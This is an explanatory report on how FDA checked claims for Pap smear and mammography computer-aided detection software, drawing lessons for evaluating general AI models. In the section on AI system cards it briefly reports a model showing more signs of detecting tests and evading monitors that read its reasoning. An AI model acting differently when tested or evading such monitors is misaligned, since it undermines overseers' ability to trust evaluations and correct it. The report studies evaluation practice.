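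Neuromedical had already asked FDA to approve a stronger claim. *P940029 S001*, a copy of FDA's record of the supplement, shows that the agency received it on January 31, 1996 and approved it on October 21. The evidence came from a study of over 16,000 patients. According to The Gray Sheet, the company could then advertise that PAPNET, on a conservative estimate, would catch "at least 7.1 [times] more false negatives" than people rereading the same number of smears by hand. It could also advertise that no other Pap smear test had approval for such a claim.

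Competitors did much of the checking in this market. In July 1996 Neuromedical sued NeoPath for false advertising and patent infringement. In a later case, *Cytyc Corp. v. Neuromedical Systems, Inc* (Parker, 1998), Cytyc and Neuromedical accused each other of violating the federal false-advertising law. The title of The Gray Sheet's *Cytyc Cites FDA Warning Letter In Second Infringement Action Against TriPath* indicates that Cytyc later used an FDA warning letter in court against another competitor. Competitors have the expertise and motive to catch exaggerations, but no reason to challenge a claim that benefits the whole industry, such as an inflated estimate of how often people misread smears.

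### What "7.1 times" meant for a laboratory

A laboratory can't tell from a ratio alone how many extra abnormal smears it will find. In this invented example, three laboratories each reread 10,000 negative smears, and PAPNET finds exactly 7.1 times as many missed abnormal smears as manual rereading, at $40 a smear.

| Laboratory | Found by manual rereading | Found with PAPNET | Extra found | PAPNET cost per extra smear found |
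|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes many mistakes | 50 | 355 | 305 | $1,300 |
| Average | 10 | 71 | 61 | $6,600 |
| Very careful | 1 | about 7 | about 6 | $66,000 |

The claim is equally true in all three laboratories, but PAPNET is about 50 times more cost-effective in the first than in the last. A buyer needs to know the laboratory's own rate of missed smears, but Neuromedical's claim did not include it and few laboratories knew it.

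Real results show the same gap between a ratio and an absolute gain. In *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, Koss, Sherman and colleagues used PAPNET on 9,666 ordinary negative smears and found definite lesions on 127, or 1.3%. They described this as 5.1 times the yield of quality-control rereading and as a 25% increase in the detection of such lesions. All three figures are correct, but someone selling the device would naturally choose the 5.1-fold increase over rereading.

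*PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, published by O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues in January 1998, reported the Armed Forces study of 5,478 smears from Air Force clinics in the United States and Japan. Laboratory staff had already called every smear normal or benign at a first reading and again at a second, manual reading. Of the smears that PAPNET left for microscope review, 448 had possibly abnormal cells. Eleven went to a panel of three technicians and three pathologists, which reclassified six as atypical, the mildest abnormal category. One of the six women was later found to have a low-grade lesion.

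PAPNET therefore found one more abnormal smear for every 913 it examined. JAMA's *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998), a news summary of the study, put the cost at $33,781 per abnormal smear, compared with $1,065 for manual rescreening. The journal's editor, George Lundberg, concluded that a prudent health system would not use the device widely.

O'Leary and colleagues estimated the cost at $5,825 to $33,781, but the news summary reported only the top figure. That figure works out at $37 a smear, close to what PAPNET cost, and the bottom one at about $6. The estimate rests on only six smears, so even at $37 a smear, chance alone could put the true cost anywhere between about $15,500 and $92,000. The comparison with manual rescreening also put PAPNET at a disadvantage. O'Leary gave the cost of manual rescreening as $3 a slide, so the $1,065 figure implies one abnormal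 smear for every 355 reread. Those were probably the easier ones to find, and PAPNET was looking for the abnormal smears that remained.

Neuromedical made a similar point in *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned* (1998), an article for managers of women's health centres. The company's vice president of marketing, Andrew Panagy, found it "amazing" that PAPNET had detected anything after two manual readings. Neuromedical also argued that the population was "skewed" towards younger, healthier military women, and pointed to 22 published studies with favourable results. O'Leary replied that the women were 12 to 88 years old and included dependants and retirees, but admitted to not knowing whether their good access to health care mattered.

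The rate of missed abnormalities probably did affect the absolute cost. If they were three times as common in another population, the cost of finding each abnormal smear would drop to about $11,000. But manual rescreening would also find more of them, so it would most likely still be much cheaper than PAPNET. The company's objection is a good reason not to apply the $33,781 figure to every laboratory, but it does little to show that PAPNET was good value.

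The study did not show that the 7.1 claim was false. FDA had checked whether Neuromedical's evidence supported the ratio, but it does not consider whether a device's benefit is worth the price. No one answered that question until doctors with no product to sell ran their own test, more than two years after FDA approved the device for sale. The government did not publish its own comparison of PAPNET, AutoPap and ThinPrep with the conventional Pap test until January 1999, when the federal agency for health care research announced that the conventional test was still the most effective tool for women at average risk (AHCPR, 1999).

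### Auditing the data

FDA also checks whether a trial took place as the maker describes it. Its outside advisers cannot do this because they see the maker's summary, not the laboratory's worksheets. Suppose a technician wrote "atypical?" on a worksheet, but the smear was entered in the study database as negative. The statistics would look normal, and only a person who compared the two records would notice the discrepancy.

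Cytyc's first application for ThinPrep shows that an audit can raise doubts about a study even after an advisory panel has recommended approval. The panel made its recommendation on June 7, 1993, according to FDA's *Cytyc Corp. Premarket Approval Of ThinPrep 2000 Processor* (1997). In February 1994, FDA investigators inspected the five trial sites. The Gray Sheet's *CYTYC THINPREP PROCESSOR WILL UNDERGO NEW CLINICALS* reports that they found deficiencies in the monitoring, protocols and record-keeping of the 3,218-patient study. In Vivo describes the outcome as a rejection by FDA, but Cytyc formally withdrew the application in March, after the investigators had raised "significant questions" about the study.

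Cytyc decided to run new trials instead of trying to repair the old data. Sullivan, its chief executive, told BioWorld, a trade news service, that Cytyc "didn't have the audit trail" it needed and almost went out of business. Its investors tried to sell it to another diagnostics company for a dollar, but that company declined because of the risk. Two emergency loans of $3 million each kept Cytyc in business. It filed again on November 22, 1995, and FDA approved ThinPrep 180 days later.

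The inspectors had found that the evidence was unreliable, not that ThinPrep didn't work. In 1994 nobody could have known that ThinPrep was good, because the records that would have shown it were in disorder, and the panel's favourable vote had depended on the same records. The argument that the audit kept a good product off the market for almost three years for the sake of paperwork relies on the new trials, which supported approval and later the claim of superiority.

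FDA can also stop reviewing everything a company submits. In 2001, reviewers became suspicious of the data in an application from Micro Detect, a maker of diagnostic tests. FDA inspected the company and several of its clinical investigators, then suspended scientific review of all Micro Detect's current and future applications until the agency was satisfied that the data were reliable. A company that submits bad data in one application therefore puts its other applications at risk.

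### What the public summaries omit

The FDA sees far more evidence than it publishes. For most devices, doctors and hospitals have only a summary, which often lacks information that a buyer would want. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six topics, including fairness (such as separate results for different patient groups), usability (such as how clinicians interact with the software) and traceability (such as records of where the data and model came from).

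The analysis covered 519 of the 1,105 summaries and excluded the other 586, which contained no relevant evidence. Of the 519, 25% had evidence on fairness, 26% on usability and 8% on traceability, and none covered all six topics. The exclusions inflate these percentages. Of all 1,105 summaries, only about 12% had evidence on fairness, and about 65% had nothing on any of the six topics.

Among the summaries Salih and colleagues analysed, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The fall in usability evidence is worrying for CAD, because the benefit of an aid depends on how clinicians respond to it. Salih and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 692 devices, in which only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the validation data and 81.6% did not give their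 ages.

If a summary omits an analysis, the maker may still have run it and sent it to FDA. Salih and colleagues note that they assessed the reporting, not the devices. But a hospital with mostly elderly patients cannot use results that only FDA has seen.

### Claims about general AI models

Developers of general AI models usually describe their tests in a system card, a document they publish with the model. System cards are often longer and franker than FDA's device summaries. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra disclosed that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning (Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). This disclosure made the company's good safety scores less convincing, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. FDA has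 to order device makers to list such limitations on a label.

No outside body has to agree that the evidence in a system card supports the developer's claims. A general model also has no approved intended use, so a developer can test it on one kind of task and advertise it for another.

The version a developer tests may also differ from the one customers get. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After o3's release in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, measured about 10%. OpenAI had probably used more computing power per problem, the released model was not identical to the earlier one, and Epoch had used a newer set of problems. The same month, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta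 noted in its announcement that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released ranked much lower.

Both models are long obsolete, but the problem remains because developers keep adjusting a model, its safeguards and its computing budget before and after release. A smaller repeat study on the exact model and settings that customers will use, like Cytyc's second study of its imaging system, would show how much these changes matter.

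Selective comparison is harder to detect, since readers can't see the results a developer leaves out. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before it released Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. But the best of many scores overstates a model's ability even if every score is genuine, and the same problem arises when a CAD maker reuses test cases.

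Ratios can also mislead in AI evaluation, often in the opposite direction from PAPNET's, by making a large number of cases seem negligible. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives dangerous answers to 0.1% of harmful requests, down from 0.5%. If people make ten million such requests a day, the model still gives 10,000 dangerous answers daily. Developers should report both the rate and the expected number of cases.

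### Outside evaluators and their freedom to publish

Some developers let outside organisations test a model before release. This is the closest thing general AI has to an FDA inspection, but the developer decides whom to invite, how long they get and what they see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about how the company had trained the model. FDA investigators, by contrast, could inspect Cytyc's trial sites and records themselves, and Cytyc had no say in their conclusions.

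Developers have legitimate reasons for some of these limits, because an evaluator may learn about unreleased products, security weaknesses or ways to make a model give instructions for building a weapon. But a developer can also use the same confidentiality terms to delay or soften an unwelcome finding without readers knowing.

A dispute in October 2026 shows how difficult this is to judge from outside. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company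 of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts do not show who is right. The researchers may have shared something they had no good reason to share, or OpenAI may have punished them for being too open with an evaluator. Either way, evaluators depend on well-informed staff to tell them which tests to run and which results to doubt. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over such a conversation will probably say less. A written agreement could state beforehand which employees may talk to the evaluator and what they may share. It could also let the developer remove specific security details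 from the evaluator's report, but not change the conclusions, and let the evaluator disclose that the developer had removed something.

The law gives such employees only partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

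### Checks that do not need a licensing regime

FDA's strongest check, approving a claim before a company makes it, requires a licensing regime, but several of its other checks do not. General false advertising law already applies to AI companies, but it assigns the burden of proof differently. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, a company suing a competitor over an advertisement must prove that the claim is false and cannot win just by showing that FDA never approved it. In the leading case, from 1990, the disputed claim was that a children's cough syrup "starts to work the instant you swallow". A rival AI developer would find it very hard to disprove a safety figure from a test it could not see or repeat.

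The FTC is in a better position, because it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it and can demand to see the evidence. California's act goes further on catastrophic risks, barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can therefore penalise a false safety claim without having approved the model. But neither the FTC's rules nor the act deals well with a figure that is accurate but badly chosen, such as the best of 27 scores.

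It would help if publication rules required a standard form listing the exact version and settings tested, the number of versions and attempts, the results of every planned comparison, and absolute numbers next to any ratio. Large customers and governments that buy AI systems could insist on such a form in their contracts. FDA's summaries suggest that if any fields were optional, many of them would soon be left blank.

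Outsiders can also test a product after release without a licence. The Armed Forces pathologists could run PAPNET on their own smears, and anyone with access to a released model can try to reproduce a developer's score, as Epoch AI did. This works well for benchmarks but less well for dangerous capabilities, which outsiders often can't measure while the safeguards are on. The results also come too late to influence the release.

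Developers could also pay for audits of their data. An auditor would compare the published results with the logs of the original test runs, including runs the developer discarded. This need not take long. If a developer had scored 2% of its transcripts wrongly, an auditor who rechecked 150 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The audit would be useful only if the auditor chose the sample and was free to publish the result.

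A voluntary audit carries no penalty for failure. Cytyc repeated its whole trial, at the risk of bankruptcy, because it could not sell ThinPrep for Pap smears until the FDA accepted its data. A developer that can release its model whatever the auditor finds has much less reason to repeat an evaluation. Customers, insurers or investors could create some of the same pressure by refusing to rely on results that nobody outside the company has checked.

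## How the requirements were loosened, and where the regulator stopped

Between 1998 and 2024, FDA moved one type of CAD software after another to a less demanding route to market. But it still required evidence about each new product, and it rejected a 2025 proposal that would have let experienced makers sell new CAD software without prior review. Developers of general AI models often release a new version within months or weeks of the last, so it matters to them how much a good result for one product should reduce the testing of the next.

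### From premarket approval to the 510(k)

| When | Type of software | What the maker had to file |
|---|---|---|
| From 1998 | CADe for mammograms, and later for chest and dental X-rays | A PMA |
| By 2012 | Some other CADe, such as software for lung CT scans | A 510(k) |
| 2017 | CADx for lesions that may be cancer | A De Novo request for QuantX, a 510(k) for later products |
| 2018 | CADt | A De Novo request for ContaCT, a 510(k) for later products |
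| 2020 | CADe for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay | A 510(k) |
| 2024 | AI for reading digital images of Pap smears | A De Novo request for Genius Cervical AI, a 510(k) for later products |

The difference between a PMA and a 510(k) is large for the maker. In the mid-1990s, FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a PMA and 20 hours reviewing a 510(k), according to *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, a 2021 proposal from the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department. The proposal also cites a 2010 survey in which device companies put the average cost of bringing a product to market at $94 million with a PMA and $31 million with a 510(k). Most of the companies that answered about 510(k)s were probably working on innovative products that needed clinical data, so $31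 million is likely too high for a routine CAD product.

Updating a device is also easier under a 510(k). FDA requires a maker with a PMA to file a supplement for a change that affects safety or effectiveness. A maker with a 510(k) needs a new one only if the change could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use.

The De Novo grants for QuantX and ContaCT each created a class II category and a predicate for later products, which opened the lighter route to competitors. FDA wrote the rules for each category after authorising one product, and QuantX's reader study had 111 cases. The risk was limited because the rules specified what later makers had to test, and FDA did not assume that their products would work as well.

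The new categories also made FDA's classifications inconsistent. From July 2017, software that helped judge whether a breast lesion was cancer was in class II, while software that only pointed to suspicious places on a mammogram stayed in class III until February 2020. FDA had classified the two types at different times, and the difference in class did not reflect their risks.

### The January 2020 order

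FDA proposed to correct this in June 2018, received comments from only two parties, and published the final order on January 22, 2020. The order moved CADe for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay from class III to class II. It replaced the PMA requirement with the special controls outlined earlier: a description of the algorithm, tests planned in advance, results for important subgroups, a detailed label, and evidence that the device improves readers' performance. The maker must also document the software's hazards, its cybersecurity and the pass/fail criteria for system tests.

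A company no longer had to file a PMA, but it still had to show that its own software improved readers' performance, which was the most important part of the old regime. The evidence may consist of "standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons, or a reader study, as applicable", so FDA can accept something less than a full reader study where it thinks that is enough.

FDA justified the change by pointing to its nearly 20 years of experience with these devices. In the ten years before the proposal, it had received no reports of problems with them. Their only recall concerned a product that a company had distributed without approval. FDA cited the same record when it declined to make post-market data a special control.

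FDA's experience reviewing applications is good evidence for this change, because reviewers who have read many of them know which tests matter and can write them down for the next maker. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence. If software fails to mark a cancer and the radiologist misses it too, nobody may ever connect the late diagnosis to the software. But FDA did not need the lack of reports to show that CADe worked, because each new maker still had to show that before selling its product.

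### Genius Cervical AI beside the Pap smear trials

FDA took a similar step for Pap smears in 2024, when it granted a De Novo request for Genius Cervical AI. The product comes from Hologic, which had bought Cytyc, the maker of ThinPrep. A scanner digitizes the slide, and the software shows the technician the cells most likely to be abnormal. The technician can also look at the rest of the image. PAPNET did much the same with its 128 pictures in 1995, but it needed a PMA.

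Hologic's study used 1,994 slides, compared with about 9,550 in the main analysis for the ThinPrep Imaging System and tens of thousands in the AutoPap trial. In the 1990s, about 4% of smears were abnormal. At that rate, 1,994 ordinary slides would include only about 80 abnormal ones, so a study of this size has to add many more.

The design also differed. NeoPath had tested AutoPap on slides as they came into the laboratory and compared two complete procedures, including the second readings. Hologic compared different ways of reading the same selected slides, much as a radiology reader study does. This needs far fewer slides because differences between patients cancel out, but it gives up some of what the larger trials measured. Readers who see many abnormal slides may be more alert than on an ordinary day, and a selected set cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm in a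 particular laboratory. In its 1994 advice, FDA had treated studies on stored slides as feasibility studies only.

Sensitivity rose, but specificity fell. Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 slides, 400 of them abnormal, and a new system raises sensitivity by five percentage points and lowers specificity by three. The laboratory would find 20 more abnormal slides and raise 288 more false alarms. That may well be a good trade-off if the 20 include serious lesions. But the same pattern would appear if readers simply became more willing to call slides abnormal. The AutoPap trial gave stronger evidence because both sensitivity and specificity improved.

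FDA had reasonable grounds for accepting the smaller study. By 2024 it had two decades of experience with software that selects parts of a ThinPrep slide, and a person still makes the diagnosis. As with radiology, the agency asked for less evidence about a familiar kind of product but still wanted a study of the product itself.

### The 2021 proposal to drop review

HHS tried to go much further on January 15, 2021, five days before a change of president. It proposed permanently exempting 84 types of device from the 510(k) requirement, which FDA had relaxed for them during the COVID-19 emergency. Eight of the 84 were types of CAD, including CADx, CADt and detection software for mammograms, chest X-rays and lung CT scans. The special controls would have stayed in force, but FDA would no longer have checked that a product met them before it went on sale.

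HHS argued that review costs money, delays products and protects established companies from competition, so it is justified only if it makes patients safer. To check this, HHS counted the reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in FDA's public database between November 2010 and November 2020. It proposed to exempt device types with no reported deaths. Seven of the eight CAD types had no reports of any kind, and the other had one, for a malfunction.

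This evidence was weaker than a ten-year count suggests. FDA had authorised the first CADx and CADt products only in 2017 and 2018, so the count covered about three years of their use. The emergency also did not show what happens without review, because it had lasted less than a year and FDA's emergency policies mostly allowed limited changes to products it had already reviewed.

HHS and FDA withdrew the proposal in April 2021, under the new administration. The notice of withdrawal, FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), explained that people report only some of the problems with devices, and that the reports may reveal little or nothing about whether a device works. HHS had also counted selectively, since one type of device was still on the list despite 52 reports of injuries. There was no evidence that HHS had consulted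 FDA or even told it about the proposal.

FDA added that HHS had ignored the four questions it had used since 1998 to decide on exemptions:

- Does this type of device have a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks?
- Is it well established what makes the device safe and effective?
- Would users notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or would the change not materially increase the risk?
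- Would the device stay in the same class after any likely change?

FDA's criticism of the report counts also applies to part of its own reasoning in 2020, when it cited the absence of reports on CADe. But less depended on that evidence in 2020, because FDA was replacing one kind of review with another, while HHS wanted to use the same sort of evidence to end review.

Device and digital health companies largely opposed the HHS proposal, according to RAPS, although it would have saved them money. Their opposition is not strong evidence that review protects patients, since a company that has already paid for clearance may be happy for its competitors to pay too.

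### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked FDA for a more limited exemption, under which a maker with at least one earlier clearance could sell further CAD products without a new 510(k). FDA (2025) published the terms in December. To sell a CADt product this way, a company would need an earlier CADt clearance. For CADe, CADx and products that combine them, an earlier clearance for any of the three would be enough. The company would also need training and transparency measures and a plan for monitoring the product after release, and would still have to meet all the special controls.

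Under these terms, a company with clearance for software that finds tooth decay on X-rays could have used that clearance to sell software that diagnoses breast cancer. The petition's justification, as Carey reported in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, was that the special controls for the three types are largely the same. But products subject to the same list of tests can still need very different test cases, readers and reference standards.

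Harrison.ai's main argument was that American patients were missing out. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post on its website, the company writes that radiologists in other countries can use software that looks for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray. In the United States, Harrison.ai's nine clearances cover 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. The company also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and an estimate that AI helps with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. According to the petition, makers often cut their products down for the American market because getting each use cleared is so burdensome.

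The burden is real for software that looks for many findings at once. Suppose a maker wants 50 positive cases for each of 100 findings, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 11 percentage points. If each image showed only one finding, the maker would need 5,000 positive images. Twelve radiologists reading each image with and without the software would produce 120,000 readings. MammoScreen's study, with 14 radiologists and 240 cases, needed 6,720. Using images that show several findings would reduce the number, but a maker would still have good reason to leave out the rarer findings. Patients with those findings would then lose the benefit of the software.

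However, makers would still have had to run the studies under the exemption, because Harrison.ai proposed to keep the special controls, which require evidence that the software improves readers' performance. A maker that complied would have saved mainly the cost and delay of FDA's review. A maker could have saved more only by relying on studies that FDA might not have accepted.

The petition drew 48 comments, most of them opposed. The Radiological Society of North America acknowledged the problems Harrison.ai described but called the exemption "inadequate and potentially harmful". The American College of Radiology (ACR) did not oppose the petition outright, but listed ten recommendations in case FDA granted it with changes. ACR (2026) warned that a company could seek clearance for a simple product just to qualify for the exemption for a more complex one. It wanted FDA to require that the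 company already have experience with the same type of device, a similar technology and a relevant kind of image. For example, clearance for a narrow neural network should not generally qualify a company for the exemption for a product built on a general-purpose foundation model.

The college also pointed out that large hospitals might be able to test an unreviewed product themselves, but small practices would have to rely on the maker's assurances, and nobody pays either of them for such testing. Buyers would also lose the public 510(k) summaries, their main source of information about these products.

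ACR was closer to Harrison.ai on one point. It suggested that FDA might accept standalone tests in place of evidence that readers improve, if use of the software were limited to people qualified to read the images unaided. Harrison.ai likes this idea because reader studies are expensive and, in its view, often unlike real practice. But a standalone test would have been a poor measure of how much AccuDetect helped readers. The software found fewer cancers by itself than its readers found without help, yet it still improved their results.

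### Why FDA refused

Harrison.ai submitted the petition on October 22, 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. By law, such a petition counts as granted if FDA does not respond within 180 days of receiving it. FDA refused it in a 16-page letter on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

In the letter, FDA rejects the idea that one clearance demonstrates a company's competence. In a 510(k), FDA compares one device with one predicate. It does not certify that the maker developed the device well, or that the same methods would suit the next one. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes FDA's view that a clearance may not even show that a manufacturer "has experience with" the processes used to develop the cleared device. For instance, the company might have bought the device from another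 firm.

FDA supported this with its own records of all the 510(k)s it had cleared under one CAD product code over several years. It had put every one of them on hold during the review, which pauses the review clock while the maker supplies more information. In each case the reasons included deficiencies in the testing methods or results, and in many cases the maker already had another authorised CAD product.

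In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same finding. If even experienced companies always fail to satisfy FDA at the first attempt, the company argues, then perhaps "the evidentiary expectations themselves merit a closer look". This is a fair point, because companies struggle to plan an efficient study when they can't predict what the reviewer will want. A hold can concern anything from a missing margin of error to a device that does not help its readers, and FDA also puts many 510(k)s for other devices on hold.

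Even so, the finding weakens the case for the petition. FDA counted only products that it eventually cleared, so the makers must have resolved its objections by correcting the tests, the analysis or the product. Under the exemption, experienced makers could have sold products like these with the problems uncorrected. Where its expectations are unclear, FDA should explain them better and earlier, and keep checking products.

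FDA also rejected the petition's argument that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. When software marks a place on a mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy, so an error may harm the patient before anyone recognises it. Carey also reports that the petition gave FDA no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan, so the makers would in effect have judged for themselves whether their safeguards matched the risk.

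### Changes agreed in advance

FDA suggested that Harrison.ai could achieve some of its aims with a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and FDA finalised its advice on using them for AI in December 2024. The current version of that advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

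The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. It has three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, with pass marks fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks.

FDA reviews every change on the list when it authorises the device. Afterwards the maker can introduce a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol and the new version passes. The plan can also cover updates that the software makes automatically.

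For example, a company might sell software that marks lung nodules on adults' chest X-rays, and plan to retrain it every year on images from more hospitals. The plan could require a test on 500 new cases from hospitals that supplied no training images, with a lower bound for sensitivity of at least 85% and no more false marks than the original version made. If the retrained software meets both conditions, the company can release it. If sensitivity rises but false marks also increase, the company can't release that version under the plan, even if its engineers think the trade-off is worthwhile.

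*FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that major changes to the intended use are generally unsuitable for such a plan, including changes that need new clinical data or add a new group of patients. The company in the example would need a new application to use its software on children or to have it estimate the chance that a nodule is cancer. If a maker departs from its plan, FDA generally considers the device adulterated and misbranded, and can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

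FDA has also limited how far products can drift through successive updates. If another company names an updated device as its predicate, it must compare its product with the version FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, small losses in one product's updates could lower the standard for the next product.

Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not solve its main problem, the amount of evidence FDA wants for software that looks for many findings. That is largely true. A plan saves the maker from repeated reviews, but the maker still has to do the tests. Plans are more useful to a company that wants to improve how a product does its current job than to one that wants to add dozens of new jobs.

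FDA kept to this approach for the newest CAD software in the months after the refusal. The foundation-model product for chest X-rays that Imaging Technology News reported in September 2026 went through its own 510(k), and in August FDA was still asking for advice on generative AI. Exemptions for other class II devices remained under discussion. AdvaMed (2026), the device industry's trade association, argued to FDA in April that unnecessary reviews of low-risk laboratory tests use up time that FDA needs for newer areas such as AI. This is a better argument for exemptions than a low count of reported harms, provided that FDA exempts devices whose failures are easy to notice.

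### What one model's record says about the next

FDA relaxed its rules for CAD after it had reviewed enough similar products to know what to test. A body that evaluates general AI models could do the same. Once it has tested a dozen models on breaking into computer networks, it will know which tasks are informative and how many attempts to allow. It could then publish a standard set of tests, which would make each evaluation faster and its result easier to predict. But this knowledge would go out of date sooner than it does in radiology. A mammogram from 2010 can still be a good test case, while a hacking task that no model can complete one year may be easy for all of them the next.

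The absence of known disasters would justify much less. A model may have been safe because it was not capable enough to do serious harm, in which case its record is almost no evidence about a more capable successor. A developer may also have released too few models to rule out a high risk. If it has released nine without a serious incident, and each had the same chance of causing one, that chance could still be as high as 28%, using a one-sided 95% bound.

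Recent models also show that one model's evaluation results can be a poor guide to the next model's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra took over the simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed to take over. If one good evaluation had exempted a developer from further testing, the later model in each pair could have gone untested.

A company that has reported bad results honestly, kept proper logs and held back a model that failed its tests deserves more trust than one that hasn't. It would be sensible to audit such a company's data less often. But an evaluator should check these practices directly rather than infer them from an earlier pass. From 2017 to 2022, FDA ran a pilot programme that assessed nine software companies to explore whether trusted firms could have a lighter review of their products. It concluded that it would need new powers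 from Congress to run such a system.

Change control plans are the most useful part of this record for general AI, because developers often adjust a model after release. A developer and an outside evaluator could agree in advance which adjustments need only a fixed set of repeat tests. Retraining a model to give clearer answers might qualify. A newly trained model would need a full evaluation, and so would an existing one that gets new tools, works longer without supervision or loses some safeguards. The developer should compare every update with the last fully evaluated version, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed.

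The plan would have to be broader than one for a CAD device. A company that retrains software to mark lung nodules can concentrate on how well it does that, but training a general model to write better code may also make it better at attacking computers. The repeat tests therefore have to cover dangerous abilities that the developer didn't mean to change, and the agreement should require a full evaluation if any of those results changes by more than a set amount.

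## What happened when the devices were used

FDA had accepted reader studies and tests on earlier films in place of evidence from ordinary practice. Once clinics and laboratories across the United States were using the software, researchers could check how well those studies and tests had predicted its effects. First-generation mammography CAD did not bring American clinics the gain they expected. Automated Pap smear readers lost accuracy when laboratories used them to speed up the work. A newer mammography program did well in a large Swedish trial.

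### How Medicare payment spread mammography CAD

FDA approval lets a company sell a device but doesn't make anyone pay for it. Few American clinics used CAD until Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, began to cover it. Manufacturers considered this coverage critical to early sales and lobbied Congress for it, according to *AIM*, a 2010 Health Imaging news report on research led by Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis. Congress had closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to judge the medical evidence.

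Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* reports that the American College of Radiology disagreed with manufacturers and strongly opposed the wording of bills that would have set payment for new technologies at 150% of the rate for film. In 2000, Congress passed a law with a smaller supplement for CAD. From April 2001, a clinic could charge up to $15 on top of the usual limit of $69.23 if it converted a screening film to digital form and had software analyse it, according to a notice from the Health Care Financing Administration (2001), which ran Medicare. By March 2003 the fee for CAD was $19.13, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

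Fenton's team estimated that radiologists used CAD on 4.8% of older Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2001 and on 26.9% in 2003. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) found that by 2008 the share for all Medicare patients was 74%, or 4.3 million of 5.8 million mammograms. Clinics with CAD received the fee whether or not the marks changed a reading. Payment was probably not the only cause of the growth, because clinics were also replacing film with digital images, which made the software easier to use. Radiologists' confidence in CAD explains less. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a later review, cites a survey in which 55% of radiologists thought CAD improved cancer detection and 74% thought a second human reader did. Yet CAD spread while double reading declined.

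### More false alarms in American clinics

In April 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of computer-aided detection in the New England Journal of Medicine. They linked records of 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 clinics in three states to cancer registries, which showed who was diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven of the clinics began using R2's ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare those clinics' results before and after.

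Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, far more than chance would explain. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at these clinics after the change, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The table applies the clinics' figures to 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer.

| | Before CAD | With CAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 9,950 healthy women | 975 | 1,274 | about 300 more |
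| Cancers found, out of 50 | 40.2 | 42.0 | about 2 more |
| Biopsies | 147 | 176 | 29 more |

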